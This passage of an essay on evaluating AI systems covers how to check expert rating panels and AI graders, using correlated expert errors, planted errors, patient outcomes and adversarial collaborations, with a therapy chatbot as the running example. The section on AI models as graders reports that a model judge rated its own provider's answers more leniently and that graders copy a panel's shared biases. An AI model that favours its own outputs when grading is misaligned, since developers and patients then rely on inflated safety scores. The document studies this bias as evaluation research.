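By Clemen and Winkler's formula, these figures mean that the eight experts are worth about 1.6 independent experts, and the five investors about 2.2. The conversion is rough because Kallen and Cooke recorded only the direction of each error. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the studies in Delft's database. Where experts' errors were correlated, models that allowed for the correlation gave better forecasts.

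Calibration does not apply directly to quality scores from 1 to 6, because there is no true value to compare them with. A developer could instead show therapists recordings of human-led sessions and ask them to predict how far each patient's depression score fell over the next month. Asking them to estimate clinics' recovery rates would be a weaker test, because Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one type of question carries over to another.

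### When the known answers come from the same school

In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), reviewers scored AI replies to counselling prompts, and the researchers checked their scores against a "gold standard" produced by consensus among the three experts who had written the scoring scheme. The six reviewers retained on the panel matched it 78.8 per cent of the time on average, a gain of 4.6 percentage points over the first round. This is good evidence that the reviewers learned the scheme, but if the three experts overvalue something, reviewers who learn to overvalue it too will match the standard more often.

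Weighting raters by their agreement with such a standard makes a shared error worse. Suppose a chatbot ran ten sessions that were equally good for patients and set homework in five of them. A therapist loyal to the school gives those five an extra point, and one who has left it doesn't. A simple average of their scores is then half a point too high whenever the chatbot sets homework. If the answer key comes from the school, the loyal therapist matches it on all ten sessions and the former member on five. Weighting them in proportion to their matches raises the error to 0.67 points. A key based on patients' recovery would reverse the weights and reduce the error to 0.33.

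Answers from outside the school can also mislead if they all depend on one cause. If the ten clinics are in a city whose largest employer has just closed, and fewer patients recover than anyone expected, even a therapist with well-judged ranges will look badly calibrated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which the usual test rejected up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 per cent. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three social science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding similar questions soon stops helping. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones, so ten clinics in ten regions are better than thirty in one.

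### Planted errors and repeated items

Planted errors test reviewers against known answers hidden in ordinary work. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts without edits, and 75 per cent of them considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply.

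If each physician has a 70 per cent chance of missing an error, independently of the others, all three members of a panel will miss it 34 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since an error that is subtle to one physician is usually subtle to the next. But these physicians were clearing a simulated inbox, and raters who know their job is to find faults may find more.

Most planted errors, such as a wrong dose, test whether evaluators are paying attention. The developer has to plant a different kind of error to test whether a framework biases their judgement: a case where a step the method usually recommends is wrong for a reason anyone can verify. For example, the chatbot might ask a patient to keep a written mood diary when her record shows that she can't read. If therapists of the invented school miss this error more often than outsiders, they are probably giving credit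 for homework without considering the patient.

Repeated items test only whether raters agree with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. Ratings from two different people were also within one point of each other 78 to 84 per cent of the time, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The study also included pairs of identical responses to identify inattentive raters. *CQA-Eval* (2025) measures how often experts repeat their own ratings of clinical answers. Repeated ratings do not reveal a consistent bias, such as a therapist always adding a point for homework.

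### Patient results, court rulings and later events

The developer could test for a homework bonus most directly by randomly assigning patients to two versions of the chatbot, identical except that one sets homework, and having the panel score sessions from both. If the panel gives the homework version 4.5 and the other 3.5, but both groups of patients improve by six points on a depression questionnaire, the extra point does not reflect benefit to patients. Random assignment matters because a therapist might otherwise set homework mainly for patients who were already getting better.

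Someone outside the school of therapy should choose the outcome, because a school that counts completed homework as progress would conclude that homework works. The study also needs far more patients than raters. In research on human therapists, the correlation between competence and outcomes was at most 0.17 in the simpler analyses. A study would need about 270 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

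Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared expert ratings with patients' own reports in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an OpenAI model checking their decisions. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. The reviewers may still be right, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a real reduction in errors might barely change the average. The ratings are evidence of better decisions, but the study did not establish that those decisions made patients healthier.

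Clinicians' use of a tool is easier to observe than patient outcomes, and it can also conflict with ratings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often judged the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies, but in live trials few clinicians used them, and those who did nearly always edited them first. Some of that reluctance may be habit. Real records are also weaker evidence when they were written by members of the same profession as the panel. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI replies with real physicians' replies, in a study of 146,000 conversations. A match shows that the AI writes like physicians, but not that its replies are good.

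In law, a court's ruling can test a panel's ratings of an AI system's predictions of who would win. It is a poorer test of whether the AI's argument was sound, since judges had much the same training as the lawyers on the panel. The test also leaves out cases that settle, a large and unusual group, because they never produce a ruling.

Later events are easiest to use as a check when they are numbers. The property investors' forecasts, for example, could be compared with published rents a year later. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested research questions generated from older astronomy papers by checking whether later papers answered them. This is harder because people have to judge what counts as an answer, and two human annotators who labelled the same 90 questions agreed with a kappa of only 0.17. Using outcomes that need this much interpretation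 reintroduces the problems of a rating panel.

### Tests that advocates and critics design together

Advocates and critics can usually explain away an unwelcome result after they see it. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides design the study together and write down beforehand which results would count against each of them. The invented school might predict that its chatbot will lower depression scores by at least five points more than a waiting list, while its critics predict a difference of no more than two. Both would agree that a result in between would be inconclusive, and a neutral team would run the trial.

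The Cogitate Consortium published the results of a large collaboration of this kind in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions that would distinguish the theories, and neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but they did not. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared, and this was mostly missing too. Some other predictions succeeded. The theories' leading supporters did not give them up, so the benefit was a public record of the specific predictions that failed.

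The same approach would work for the case of the patient who hasn't left her flat for four days. One school gave the suggested walk a 5 and the other gave it a 1. The first might predict that patients who get this advice will go out more in the following week, and the second that more of them will stop using the chatbot. If both predictions came true, the schools would know that they disagree about which result matters more, and no further trial could settle that.

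### AI models as graders

Once a panel has scored a few hundred replies, a developer may train an AI model to predict the panel's scores and use it to grade thousands more. The model can't predict one rater's careless slip, but it can learn to add a point for homework because every rater does. It may therefore reproduce the shared framework more consistently than any member of the panel. In the earlier numerical example, if a grader perfectly predicted the average score of unlimited raters from one school, its scores would have a correlation of only 0.82 with quality.

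Checking the grader against more ratings from the same people will not reveal this. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) uses human ratings held back from training as its gold standard, which is a sound way to test how well a grader imitates human raters. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) relies on two model judges of emotional support, partly because their ratings agreed well with the average of two experts' ratings (kappa of 0.63 to 0.72). But the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40 on one of the three qualities, whether a reply endorsed the user's view, so their average was an unreliable standard for that quality.

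Even a model that nobody has tuned to a panel tends to favour some qualities over others. When Kiuchi and colleagues compared model graders with counselling experts, the models often gave credit for a respectful tone and quick planning in sessions that the experts criticised for shallow emotional reflection.

Models may also favour related models. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. A safe model should detect that information is missing. The table shows how often each model instead answered overconfidently, as though it had all the information.

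| Model tested | Judged by GPT-5.5 alone | Judged by the three models from other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 per cent | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 per cent | 33 per cent |

GPT-5.5 ranked second when it judged its own answers and third when the other models judged them. Part of the difference arises because GPT-5.5 judged every model more leniently than the other judges did. After Afrasyab adjusted for leniency, the margin by which GPT-5.5 favoured itself fell from 16 percentage points to about 10, which is not statistically significant on its own. Across all four models, the tendency of judges to favour answers from their own provider had a p-value of 0.04, the lowest the test could produce, because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models. The evidence for favouritism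 is therefore suggestive, but the change in GPT-5.5's apparent safety is large enough that no developer should rely on its own model as the only judge.

Adding judges from other companies did not solve the problem. Two independent clinicians read 50 of the answers. One found appropriate caution in 52 per cent and the other in 70 per cent, while the four models' figures ranged from 66 to 84 per cent. All four models approved 31 of the answers, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. That clinician may have been too strict, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one. But the models' ratings agreed more closely than the clinicians' did, so their agreement would have made the result look more certain than it was. Mao found a larger gap in agreement, with a kappa of 0.60 between two leading models and 0.17 between the two humans.

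An overall agreement figure can also hide where a grader fails. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Six people had rated how well each note described the change. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely GPT-4's ratings agreed with the panel's median, and how closely each person's ratings agreed with the median of the other five.

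| Messages | Share of all messages | GPT-4 | One human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six raters agreed | 8.5 per cent | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ratings within one point | 46.5 per cent | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Contested | 45 per cent | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| All | 100 per cent | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Despite the overall figure of 0.41, GPT-4 was nearly useless as a guide to the panel's view on almost half of the messages. Humans also did worse on these messages, but not as badly.

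On another task, GPT-4-turbo appeared to do better than human raters on disputed summaries of code. It matched the panel's median fairly well (0.41 to 0.45), while the human raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. He and colleagues then replaced the model with a human rater and used only the remaining raters to decide which summaries were disputed. That human appeared to beat the others by a similar margin. The researchers had picked the summaries because the raters disagreed about them, so any rater whose scores were not used in the selection would look good by comparison.

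These results come from software engineering, but the same check works for a therapy chatbot. A developer can report the grader's agreement separately for sessions on which the schools disagreed, next to the figure for a therapist whose scores were not used to choose those sessions. The developer should also test the grader with planted errors. When Mao gave a model judge later papers from a different research question, it still marked them as addressing the original question 20 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the right papers.
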